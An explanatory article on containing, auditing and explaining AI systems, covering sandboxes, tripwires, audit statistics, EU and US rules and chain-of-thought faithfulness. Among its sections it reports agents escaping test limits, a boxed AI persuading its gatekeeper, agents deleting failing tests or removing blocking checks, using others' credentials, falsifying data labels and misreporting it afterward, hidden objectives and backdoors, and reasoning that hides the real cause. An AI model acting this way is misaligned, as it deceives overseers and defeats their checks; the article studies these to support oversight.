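# Explaining and verifying the decisions of contained AI systems

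## What containment, explanation and verification mean

Containment means running an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through limited, monitored channels. Developers and government testers contain systems they do not yet trust, such as a new model before its release or a programming assistant that works on a copy of a company's software. Someone must then judge the system's output and decide whether to act on it, give the system more freedom or shut it down. Explanation and verification can both help with that decision. An explanation is an account, in words, scores or diagrams, of why the system produced a particular output or action. Verification establishes that a stated property holds over a stated range of cases, by proof or by a check that does not depend on trusting the system. An audit is a structured investigation, often using both, of whether a system has properties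 that its developer or a regulator cares about.

### Early proposals

The idea of containment predates the AI systems it now applies to. In a 2009 talk, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed building advanced AI inside a simulated world that receives no information from ours. The isolation would be incomplete, because people have to observe the simulation from outside. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of the talk, adds that the intelligences inside must not be able to detect the observers' reactions, since they could use them to persuade the observers to let them out.

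An oracle is a less extreme design, a confined system with no physical manipulators that only answers questions in text. Its answers are the main danger, according to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had tested this in a role-playing game. He played the boxed AI, and another person played a gatekeeper who stood to earn $10 by keeping him in. He argued his way out in three of five attempts. A game between humans is weak evidence about machines, but it shows that words alone can be enough to persuade a gatekeeper. One remedy in the paper is to limit the oracle's answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Each answer then carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. That leaves little room for persuasion, although a long series of answers could still add up to a message.

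*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats containment as a computer security problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with human-level ability across most tasks. The paper's example is a program that tries to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. To raise its score, a capable enough program could find the same bugs, then exploit flaws in the underlying software and end up running code on the server.

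A container should therefore do six things, in their account:

- block unintended channels in and out
- keep the system from controlling its own logs
- support automatic checks that shut the system down and that it cannot remove
- make runs repeatable
- restore the hardware to a clean state after a test
- keep parallel tests from communicating

Much of this list protects the evidence rather than the outside world. Investigators need accurate logs and repeatable runs to find out later why a system acted as it did. Babcock and colleagues also point out that developers learn what a system would do by testing it, but the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

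They sort containment by how much it hinders work with the system. Light containment is about as much trouble as using another software library, and medium containment makes the work noticeably slower or harder. Heavy containment, such as an output channel with room for only a few multiple-choice answers, severely limits the system's usefulness. A year later, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, called containment a tool for testing and not a long-term solution, and warned that researchers who find a container too restrictive may break something critical to get round it.

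The guidelines also discuss tripwires, mechanisms that halt a system when they detect something wrong. A technical tripwire responds to how the system's code executes, such as code running where it should not. A semantic tripwire responds to the content of the system's plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. In 2017 it seemed too early to design semantic tripwires because nobody knew what algorithms the systems would use. Such tripwires also need a way to read a plan from the system's internals and confirm that the reading is correct, which no container provides.

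### Language models and their sandboxes

Most of the AI systems that people contain today are language models. A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, and training adjusts them over an enormous number of examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing an input, so they differ from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

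No programmer writes the rules that such a network follows, so nobody can look up the reason for an output in the source code. An investigator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, but these are at first just a long list of unlabelled numbers.

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This helps them with hard problems. The chain of thought reads like a record of reasoning, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so researchers need to test whether it matches what caused the answer.

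An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to do something such as run a command or open a file. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new input. Containing an agent therefore mostly means controlling where its tool calls run and what they can reach. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment used for this purpose.

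The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a set of sandboxes that other testers have adopted, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a layout in which the model and the testing program, Inspect, both run outside the sandbox. Inspect sends the model's commands into the sandbox to be executed. AISI grades the isolation on three axes: the tools the model may use, the barrier between the sandbox and the host computer, and access to the network. The container that Babcock and colleagues had in mind in 2016 encloses the software the AI runs on, while Inspect's sandbox encloses the AI's actions.

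In 2026, AI agents acted against real organisations while being tested, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describe. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, then tightened its testing practices. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the new defaults for cybersecurity tests: no internet access, no outside connection except to the model, and a check before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. A monitor blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reported that the company had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations by October.

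### Why somebody has to judge the output

A system that let nothing out would be of no use to anyone, not even as a test subject. Take an invented case. An online shop lists each customer's orders ten to a page, and the page crashes for a customer with 23 orders when she opens page three, because the program tries to read ten more orders and only three are left. The shop gives the problem to a coding agent in a sandbox, which holds a copy of the shop's code and has no route to the live site. The agent proposes a patch, a small change to the program, of one line:

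`end = min(start + size, total)`

Here `start` is the number of orders on earlier pages (20), `size` is the length of a full page (10) and `total` is the number of orders (23). The page now stops at the smaller of 30 and 23. The agent explains that it traced the crash to the last page, which can be shorter than the others, and capped the count there.

Narrowing the channel doesn't help this shop. Even this one line is 240 bits at eight bits a character, as much as about 150 answers from an oracle that can only reply "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and ordinary patches run to hundreds of lines. A programmer has to look at the patch and decide. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a set of talk slides with the same title as the 2016 paper, raises the question of which outputs people may look at and who may do so. People have to answer that question, and the slides leave the container to enforce their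 answer.

Anthropic notes that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions but don't explain why the model took them, so it used other methods to investigate the 2026 incidents. One is resampling, or rerunning a model many times from one point in a recorded run, with or without edits, to see what it does.

The programmer might want to know why the agent wrote this line, whether it would work the same way on other bugs, or whether the new line can ever crash the page. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

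### Why did it do this?

The agent's reason contains a claim about the program and a claim about the agent. The first is that the last page can be shorter than the others and the old code ignored that, which the programmer can confirm in a minute by reading the code. The second is that the agent made the change *because* it had traced the crash to the short page, and the patch is no evidence for or against that. The agent might have copied the identical line from a colleague's unfinished fix that happened to be in the sandbox. The patch and the stated reason would be the same, but the claim about the agent would be false.

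An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the output inside the system, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two properties strictly separate. They describe a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for the judge, since legal consequences depend on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible even when the output is wrong.

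Asking people whether an explanation seems right measures only its plausibility, because they cannot see what the model did. If they could, Jacovi and Goldberg point out, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people make better decisions with explanations also fails to show whether the explanations describe how the model works. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, a system highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever its answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

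A better test does not rely on the explanation and can refute it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) defends this standard. In the shop's case, an investigator could delete the colleague's fix and resample the agent from the moment before it would have found the file. If the line stops appearing, copying was probably the cause and the stated reason is doubtful. If the line keeps appearing, the stated reason has survived one attempt to refute it but is not proven, because capping a count in this way is a common idiom and the agent may have produced it from habit without tracing anything.

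Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs. They ask for measures of how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and kinds of input. Researchers have not yet agreed on such measures. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

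### Would it do this in other cases?

Suppose the agent's stated reason was faithful, and the agent did trace the crash to the short last page. The next day the programmer asks it to speed up the shop's search, an automatic test keeps failing, and the agent deletes the test. The earlier explanation gave no warning of this because it covered only one decision about one bug. At most, it suggested that this agent looks for the cause of a failure before it changes code, a hypothesis that only other cases can test.

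Checking a random sample of a system's answers can put a limit on its error rate without any explanation of how it reached them. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests doing this with questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time. If a thousand checked answers contain no error, the error rate is below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, because at that rate all thousand would be correct only about 5 percent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

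Checkers should choose which answers to check only after the system has given them all, since a system that can recognise a test may behave differently in it. This precaution matters more than it used to because, as Bengio and colleagues report, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The 0.3 percent figure applies only to tasks like those in the sample, so a thousand good repairs to order pages would be weak evidence of how the agent handles the shop's payment code.

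### Can it ever do that?

Suppose finally that the agent hands over the line with no reason at all. The programmer can still prove it correct. She first needs a specification, the exact statement of the property to be verified. For whole numbers with 0 ≤ start ≤ total and size ≥ 1, she could require that

- start ≤ end ≤ total, so the page never reads past the last order
- end ≤ start + size, so the page never shows more orders than fit
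- end equals either total or start + size, so the page leaves out no order for which it has room

The smaller of two numbers is one of the two and no larger than either, which proves everything except start ≤ end. That also holds, because total and start + size are both at least as large as start. The proof is valid whether the agent copied the line, guessed it or reasoned its way to it.

The proof shows only that the code meets the specification. If the programmer had written down only the first requirement, a patch with `end = start` would have passed, and every customer would have seen an empty page. The proof also applies only within the stated range. It does not cover a customer with 23 orders who types "page 9" into the address bar, because that sets `start` to 80, which is larger than `total`.

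The proof also concerns one line of code, not the agent that wrote it. "This agent never puts a back door into the shop's software" is an absence claim, a claim that a system lacks some property. It covers every task anyone might give the agent and everything the agent might read while working. A three-sentence proof can't establish that, and a theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding such questions for every possible program. The proof gives the shop grounds to merge this patch, but not to let the agent merge the next one without review.

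## Stating the claim and obtaining the access to test it

Suppose the shop's owner says that she doesn't trust the coding agent. That worry is too vague to test, so an auditor first has to turn it into a claim that some observation could refute. The claim may be about the cause of one decision, a capability or tendency of the agent, the rate at which it fails, or the absence of some property. The kind of claim determines how much testing and how much access to the system the auditor needs.

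### What evidence settles a claim

The claim "the agent capped the count because it had traced the crash to the short last page" is about one cause. To test it, the auditor can resample the agent with the suspected cause changed or look for the cause in the activations. Watching the agent fix a hundred other bugs would not help much, because the claim covers only this patch.

A single success is enough to prove a capability claim. If the agent writes a working back door when the auditor asks for one, it can write back doors, but if it fails, she learns only that her requests did not bring the ability out. Claims about tendencies also start with a single case, since one deleted test proves that the agent sometimes deletes tests. OpenAI searches for such cases with auditor agents, which are AI systems that alter a task, observe the model's response and adjust their next attempt. They have caught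 models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These cases prove that the behaviours exist but not how often they occur, because the auditor agents deliberately seek out situations in which a model misbehaves.

To test a claim about a rate, such as "the agent deletes a failing test in fewer than one task in a thousand", the auditor needs a random sample of the tasks that the shop will actually assign. She also needs to decide beforehand what counts as a deletion, because an agent that changes a test so that it always passes does the same damage as one that deletes it.

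Claims that something is absent are the hardest to verify. One counterexample refutes "this agent has no hidden objective", but no number of clean runs proves it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) base their position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, on this asymmetry. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or set bounds on bias, but deny that such tests can show the absence of deception or of a hidden objective. Their reason is that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

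Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the agent has a hidden objective. If an agent with such an objective would pass all her tests, a clean record leaves her estimate at 2 percent, however many tests she runs. If her tests would expose half of all such agents, a clean record lowers her estimate to about 1 percent. How much a clean record tells her therefore depends on how likely the tests are to detect the fault, which researchers measure by planting known faults in models.

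### How much a clean record proves

A thousand correct answers in a row put the error rate below about 0.3 percent, and the same calculation works for any number of runs. If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

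Ten thousand runs without a failure thus give an upper bound of 0.0003, or about 300 failures in a million uses, though the true number could be zero. A single failure among the 10,000 runs raises the bound to about 474 in a million. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks has a 37 percent chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure, so more than a third of audits of that size would miss the problem.

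The number of runs needed rises quickly as the failure rate to be established falls. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million, the auditor needs three million runs without a failure. At ten minutes each, they would take one machine 57 years, or a thousand machines about three weeks. This is feasible for a large developer but not for the shop.

All of this assumes the runs are independent, the test cases resemble real use, and the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

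Test cases that repeat one another are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 tasks, each run 100 times, and that whether the agent fails depends only on the task. The auditor then has evidence about only 100 tasks. Her bound is 3/100, or 30,000 failures in a million, a hundred times higher than if she had treated the runs as independent.

The test cases may also leave out part of the real work, such as the shop's payment code. If one task in a hundred concerns payments, and the agent could fail every one of those, the ceiling rises from 300 failures in a million to about 10,300. Nearly all of these would be in payments, where a failure does the most harm. OpenAI tries to make its tests more like real use by taking past conversations, removing identifying details, and having a new model continue them. For agents, another language model simulates the responses to tool calls,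 but inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that they are simulated.

Random sampling is nearly useless for finding a failure that somebody has deliberately made rare. A backdoor in a model, unlike one in the shop's software, is a response to a trigger that the model learned in training. If the trigger is a particular string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion candidates, and 10,000 random guesses have roughly a one in 21 million chance of hitting it. Developers can also spoil a sample without deliberately making a failure rare. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers who know the test cases can correct the model's outputs on those cases and leave the underlying flaw in place.

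The remaining assumption fails when a model recognises a test. OpenAI found in a recent study that models with a high rate of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the evaluation instead of the task) respected warnings *more* often in production than in comparable test cases. This surprised the testers, since one would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the scores remained useful for ranking models. But to bound the failure rate in production, an auditor needs the rate in testing to match it. She can't simply add a safety margin if she doesn't know whether the test overstates or understates the failure rate.

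### What each level of access permits

An auditor who sees only outputs cannot solve these problems by sampling better. Casper and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. They distinguish five forms of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of her choice | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated attacks that need only outputs |
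| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Attacks guided by gradients, direct changes to activations, study of internal mechanisms, further training |
| White-box | Full access to weights and activations | All of the above, plus copying the model |
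| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, the developer's own test results | Review of the data and of development decisions, better-aimed tests |

Gradients explain much of the difference between the upper and lower rows. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output. An attacker who has it can move towards an input that makes the system fail instead of trying inputs blindly. The method works less directly on text than on images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. An auditor with white-box access can get round this by altering the model's activations. If the model still behaves well, she has better grounds for confidence than if it had only withstood a list of clever prompts.

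An auditor who wants to say that a model *cannot* do something, and not just that it declined, should try to train the ability back through further training, or fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training, which had left the underlying abilities in place.

They also describe how internal access could support an absence claim. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. With black-box access, she can compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users, but her questions may not reveal a difference. With access to the model's activations, she can train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the user's politics from them. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart, the model lacks the information it would need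 to tailor its answers. This is stronger evidence, but it requires ruling out every possible classifier. Auditors usually try simple probes, and a model might encode the information in a form that a simple probe misses.

Black-box access can also hide which part of a system produced a behavior. When a contained agent refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter on its output. The two look the same to the tester, but a refusal that comes from the filter will disappear if somebody removes the filter. Outside-the-box access helps here and is often easy to provide. Documents can reveal shortcuts in development, and the developer's own test results show an outside auditor what hasn't been tested yet.

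*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system and works regardless of the system's internals. The paper also describes the results of such audits as guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That description is reasonable for a credit-scoring program, which cannot detect an audit, but too strong for a language model that can. The argument for a minimum still holds, because documents and internal measurements are of little use to an auditor who cannot check them against what the system does.

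Developers have a fair reason to resist deeper access, since an auditor might leak the model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. A developer can let auditors write their analyses against a mock model and then run the code on the real one, so that the weights never leave its servers. It can also host auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, or bind them by confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. None of these measures is unusual, but developers have little incentive to offer them unless the law requires it.

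### What the rules require

Current law contains duties to explain and duties to test. Most of the duties to explain are in the European Union's AI Act, and most of those have not started to apply.

Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, to make them transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use them) to interpret the output. Under Article 14, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee these systems must be able to understand their capacities and limitations, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on them and correctly interpret their output. Seth and Sankarapu object that the article sets no threshold for how faithful an interpretation must be. A coloured map of the words that supposedly influenced a decision might satisfy it even if those words had no influence.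 *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that clear standards are lacking for judging whether oversight is effective or whether an overseer understands a system well enough.

Regulators have some time to work this out. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of both articles from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, which include recruitment and credit. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

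Article 86 gives people the right to demand an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not explicitly require these explanations to be faithful, though a court might interpret "meaningful" to require accuracy.

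The 2026 regulation did not postpone this right, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces from the consolidated text. Its practical effect today is unclear because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

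American courts have had a similar difficulty with human experts. Judges could not redo a government agency's technical analysis, so they checked whether it had kept a record and given reasons. Caputo (2026) observes in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that even when courts did look at the substance, they often asked whether a decision was plausible rather than correct. For agencies that use AI, he proposes "deference to audit", under which courts would defer to an agency that had audited its AI tools against set standards of accuracy and fairness. Courts would then rely less on the agency's reasons and more on the auditor's evidence.

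Duties to test are further along. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The duty began on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

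California's September 2025 law SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to disclose critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the developers themselves vouch for these reports. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required an outside party to judge a model's safety.

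Outside auditors do appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The accord is voluntary and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, creates no new regulatory requirements. It describes four layers of control:

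- internal monitoring of models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

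The auditors' task is less settled than the dates. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it as assessing whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, while the White House's December statement says an auditor will "monitor model safety". The claim that controls work is mostly about rates, such as how often a monitor catches a forbidden action, and an auditor can test it by staging such actions. The claim that a model is safe could include the absence of hidden objectives, which staged actions alone cannot establish. The accord also sets no common testing method, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different amounts of scrutiny. Casper and colleagues argue that interpreting an audit result properly requires knowing the auditor's access and methods, so it would help if the companies published both.

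### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu try to measure the audit gap for each legal or voluntary instrument. The gap runs from the level of access that independent verifiers can currently obtain (V) to the level implicit in the evidence the instrument accepts (A). They colour an instrument green if V reaches A, amber if V falls short but special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if verifiers have no such access at scale.

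Their inventory, which predates the accord, has 21 rows. They count 17 as governance instruments adopted since 2019, across 13 jurisdictions, and use the rest for comparison. They rate SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047 and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems red, and Article 55 and most of the others amber. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, is partly green, because it is mostly limited to claims that behavioural tests can support, such as robustness to specified inputs.

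How much of this is measurement? Seth and Sankarapu say openly that they checked only four rows against the primary legal text, and that V depends partly on what a verifier *should* be able to obtain. The colours also don't follow from their definition. Nine rows assume nothing beyond behavioural access, which verifiers already have, so all nine should be green. Eight of them are amber, and the ninth, Singapore's, is only partly green. SB 53 and Article 55 have identical access codes but different colours. (The paper also speaks of four red rows where its table has three, apparently because it counts SB 1047 twice.)

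The colours seem instead to track the access an auditor would need to test the strongest claim that Seth and Sankarapu read into each instrument. SB 53 requires a report on catastrophic risk. They infer that a meaningful report would have to establish the absence of hidden objectives, and they colour the row accordingly. A lawyer who reads the statute as a disclosure rule would see a much smaller gap. The inventory is best read as informed opinion. Their main argument doesn't depend on it, because a concealing model and an honest one can produce the same test record under any statute.

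They conclude that auditors need interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, for high-stakes absence claims, but that it is not yet mature enough to settle them. One obstacle is that networks represent more features than they have units, so a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. A probe can also give reproducible readings of something that plays no part in the behaviour at issue.

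Their remedy is a pilot scheme built around claims of a fixed form: in context C, the model reliably does X. For a claim that a model refuses to help with biological weapons, say, the developer would supply three pieces of internal evidence:

- a probe that detects such requests
- an experiment identifying components without which the refusals drop off
- a comparison showing that this machinery appeared during safety training

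An outside verifier would reproduce each result on sealed hardware, against thresholds that the developer cannot lower, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think the probes and smaller experiments are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models above about 400 billion, the full set is still an aspiration. They would reconsider if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives from behaviour alone.

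Auditors who can't wait for that can change the claim instead. Seth and Sankarapu discuss AI control, the design of safeguards that limit the damage even if the model is misaligned, and regard it as a complement to internal evidence. This approach may suit the shop better. The auditor could try to show that no patch from the agent reaches the live site without a programmer's approval, rather than that the agent never writes a back door. This claim concerns a small amount of ordinary software, which the auditor can read and might even prove correct. However, the shop would still rely on a programmer to recognise a back door, quite possibly with the agent's own explanation of the patch in front of her.

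## Reading the system's own account of its reasons

The programmer who reviews the agent's patch can read the chain of thought that the agent wrote while it worked, or she can ask it afterwards why it changed the line. Both take little effort, and neither requires access to the model's weights or activations. She can read the chain of thought only if the developer releases it, though, and many products show users only a summary. Even professional testers sometimes can't see it. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo had to use GPT-5.5 for some comparisons because it could not see the chains of thought of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol.

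### Why the reasoning might match the cause

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, the network passes data through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation can follow one another. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down an intermediate result, read it back as input and continue from there. A model that multiplies two seven-digit numbers this way will write out partial products. If someone alters one of them halfway through, the final answer will probably change too, because the written working is part of what causes the answer.

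The system's written reasoning also tends to be readable. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's alignment team (gdmalignment, 2026), attributes this to the first stage of training, in which models learn from ordinary human language and so tend to think in it.

Neither point helps much with a decision that fits into a single pass through the network. The shop's patch is one short line in a common idiom. An agent that had copied it from a colleague's file could settle on it in its activations, then write a paragraph about tracing the crash, even though that paragraph had no effect on the patch. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) calls this kind of text "CoT-as-rationalization" and text that contributes to the decision "CoT-as-computation", but the two can look identical to a reader.

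Training can also make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of what caused its decision. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, the model learns to write such reasoning, whatever it then does.

### Asking afterwards

An answer to a later question is further from the cause, because the agent writes it after the patch exists and to suit the programmer's question. Some systems also delete the earlier reasoning before the next turn, so the agent has to infer its reasons from the visible record, much as a colleague would.

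In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared one such answer with the computation behind it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The answer was plausible but unfaithful to the computation, though nothing suggests an attempt to deceive. The model presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

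Other false answers look less innocent. Apollo gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When answering some follow-up questions, Astra repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections to what it had falsified earlier. A model that has misreported its work may therefore do so again when asked about it.

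Models seem to have some access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added a concept's activation pattern to a running model and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. This is far better than guessing among all possible concepts, but too low to make the model's reports reliable.

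OpenAI has tried to improve such answers by changing how it rewards them. In its "confessions" method, published in December 2025, the model finishes a task and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The developers reward the report only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the task, so the model loses no reward by admitting a shortcut. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases on average. A confession is still limited to what the model can detect about itself, so Claude 3.5 Haiku could have reported honestly on its addition and still described the wrong method.

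### The hint experiment

To check a system's explanation of why it made a decision, researchers need to know the actual cause, which is usually what they are trying to find out. In the hint experiment, they know the cause because they supply it.

An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, and it answers C. She then asks the same question with a clue that points to B, such as a user's remark that B looks right. If the model now answers B, the clue is the likely reason, because nothing else in the prompt changed. If the model's stated reasoning argues for B on the merits and never mentions the clue, that account is unfaithful.

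Some answers would have changed even without the clue, because models give varying answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with four options, and never chooses the option the clue will suggest. With the clue, it switches to that option on 30 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 6. If random switches spread evenly, each of the remaining options received 3, so about 3 of the 30 switches to the clue's option were also random and the clue caused about 27. If the reasoning mentions the clue in 9 cases, the rate of mention is 9/27, or 33 percent, rather than 9/30.

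Turpin and colleagues introduced the experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One clue was a user's suggestion. A subtler one was a set of worked examples at the top of the prompt, with the options arranged so that the right answer was always A. When the clues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote arguments for the wrong answers. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the clue.

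Those models had not gone through the later training that rewards long reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment on two models that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. The six kinds of clue included an answer hidden in the question's metadata and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the models used a clue, Claude mentioned it 25 percent of the time and R1 39 percent, after a correction for random switches of answer. For the unauthorised-access clue, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

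Both models mentioned clues less often on harder questions. Copying an answer from a clue takes one step however hard the question is, so this result need not contradict the idea that hard tasks force a model to write its working down. The models weren't leaving the clue out to save space, since the unfaithful texts were longer on average than the faithful ones.

Chen and colleagues also trained a model in six environments where it earned a reward for choosing a wrong answer that a clue pointed to. It learned to follow the clue in more than 99 percent of cases. In five of the six environments, it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

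### Faithfulness and monitorability

METR replied to this research in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. METR made the clues harder to use, so that a model had to reason before it could get the answer from a clue. The models then nearly always wrote out that reasoning. METR concluded that reasoning text remains informative about thinking that is too complex for the model to do without writing it out.

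This is a good reply to worries about long plans. To deceive its developers over many steps, an agent would have to keep track of what it had told them and what it still had to do, which at present probably requires text. The reply doesn't help the shop's programmer, because copying a line from a file is as simple as using Chen's clues.

METR's experiment also bears on monitorability, the extent to which a reader can infer from the text what she needs to know about the system's behaviour. This differs from faithfulness, because a chain of thought might leave out half the causes of an action and still contain a plan to delete the failing test, which is enough for the programmer to step in. It could also be complete and accurate but so long or oddly worded that no reader would find the relevant sentence.

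Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed three kinds of test for this property in *Monitoring Monitorability*, and OpenAI now uses all three. In each, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did.

- In an intervention test, the experimenters change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
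- In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the experimenters can measure some property of the result, such as whether the code cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

The hint experiment is a test of the intervention kind, so a model can do badly on it and well on the other two.

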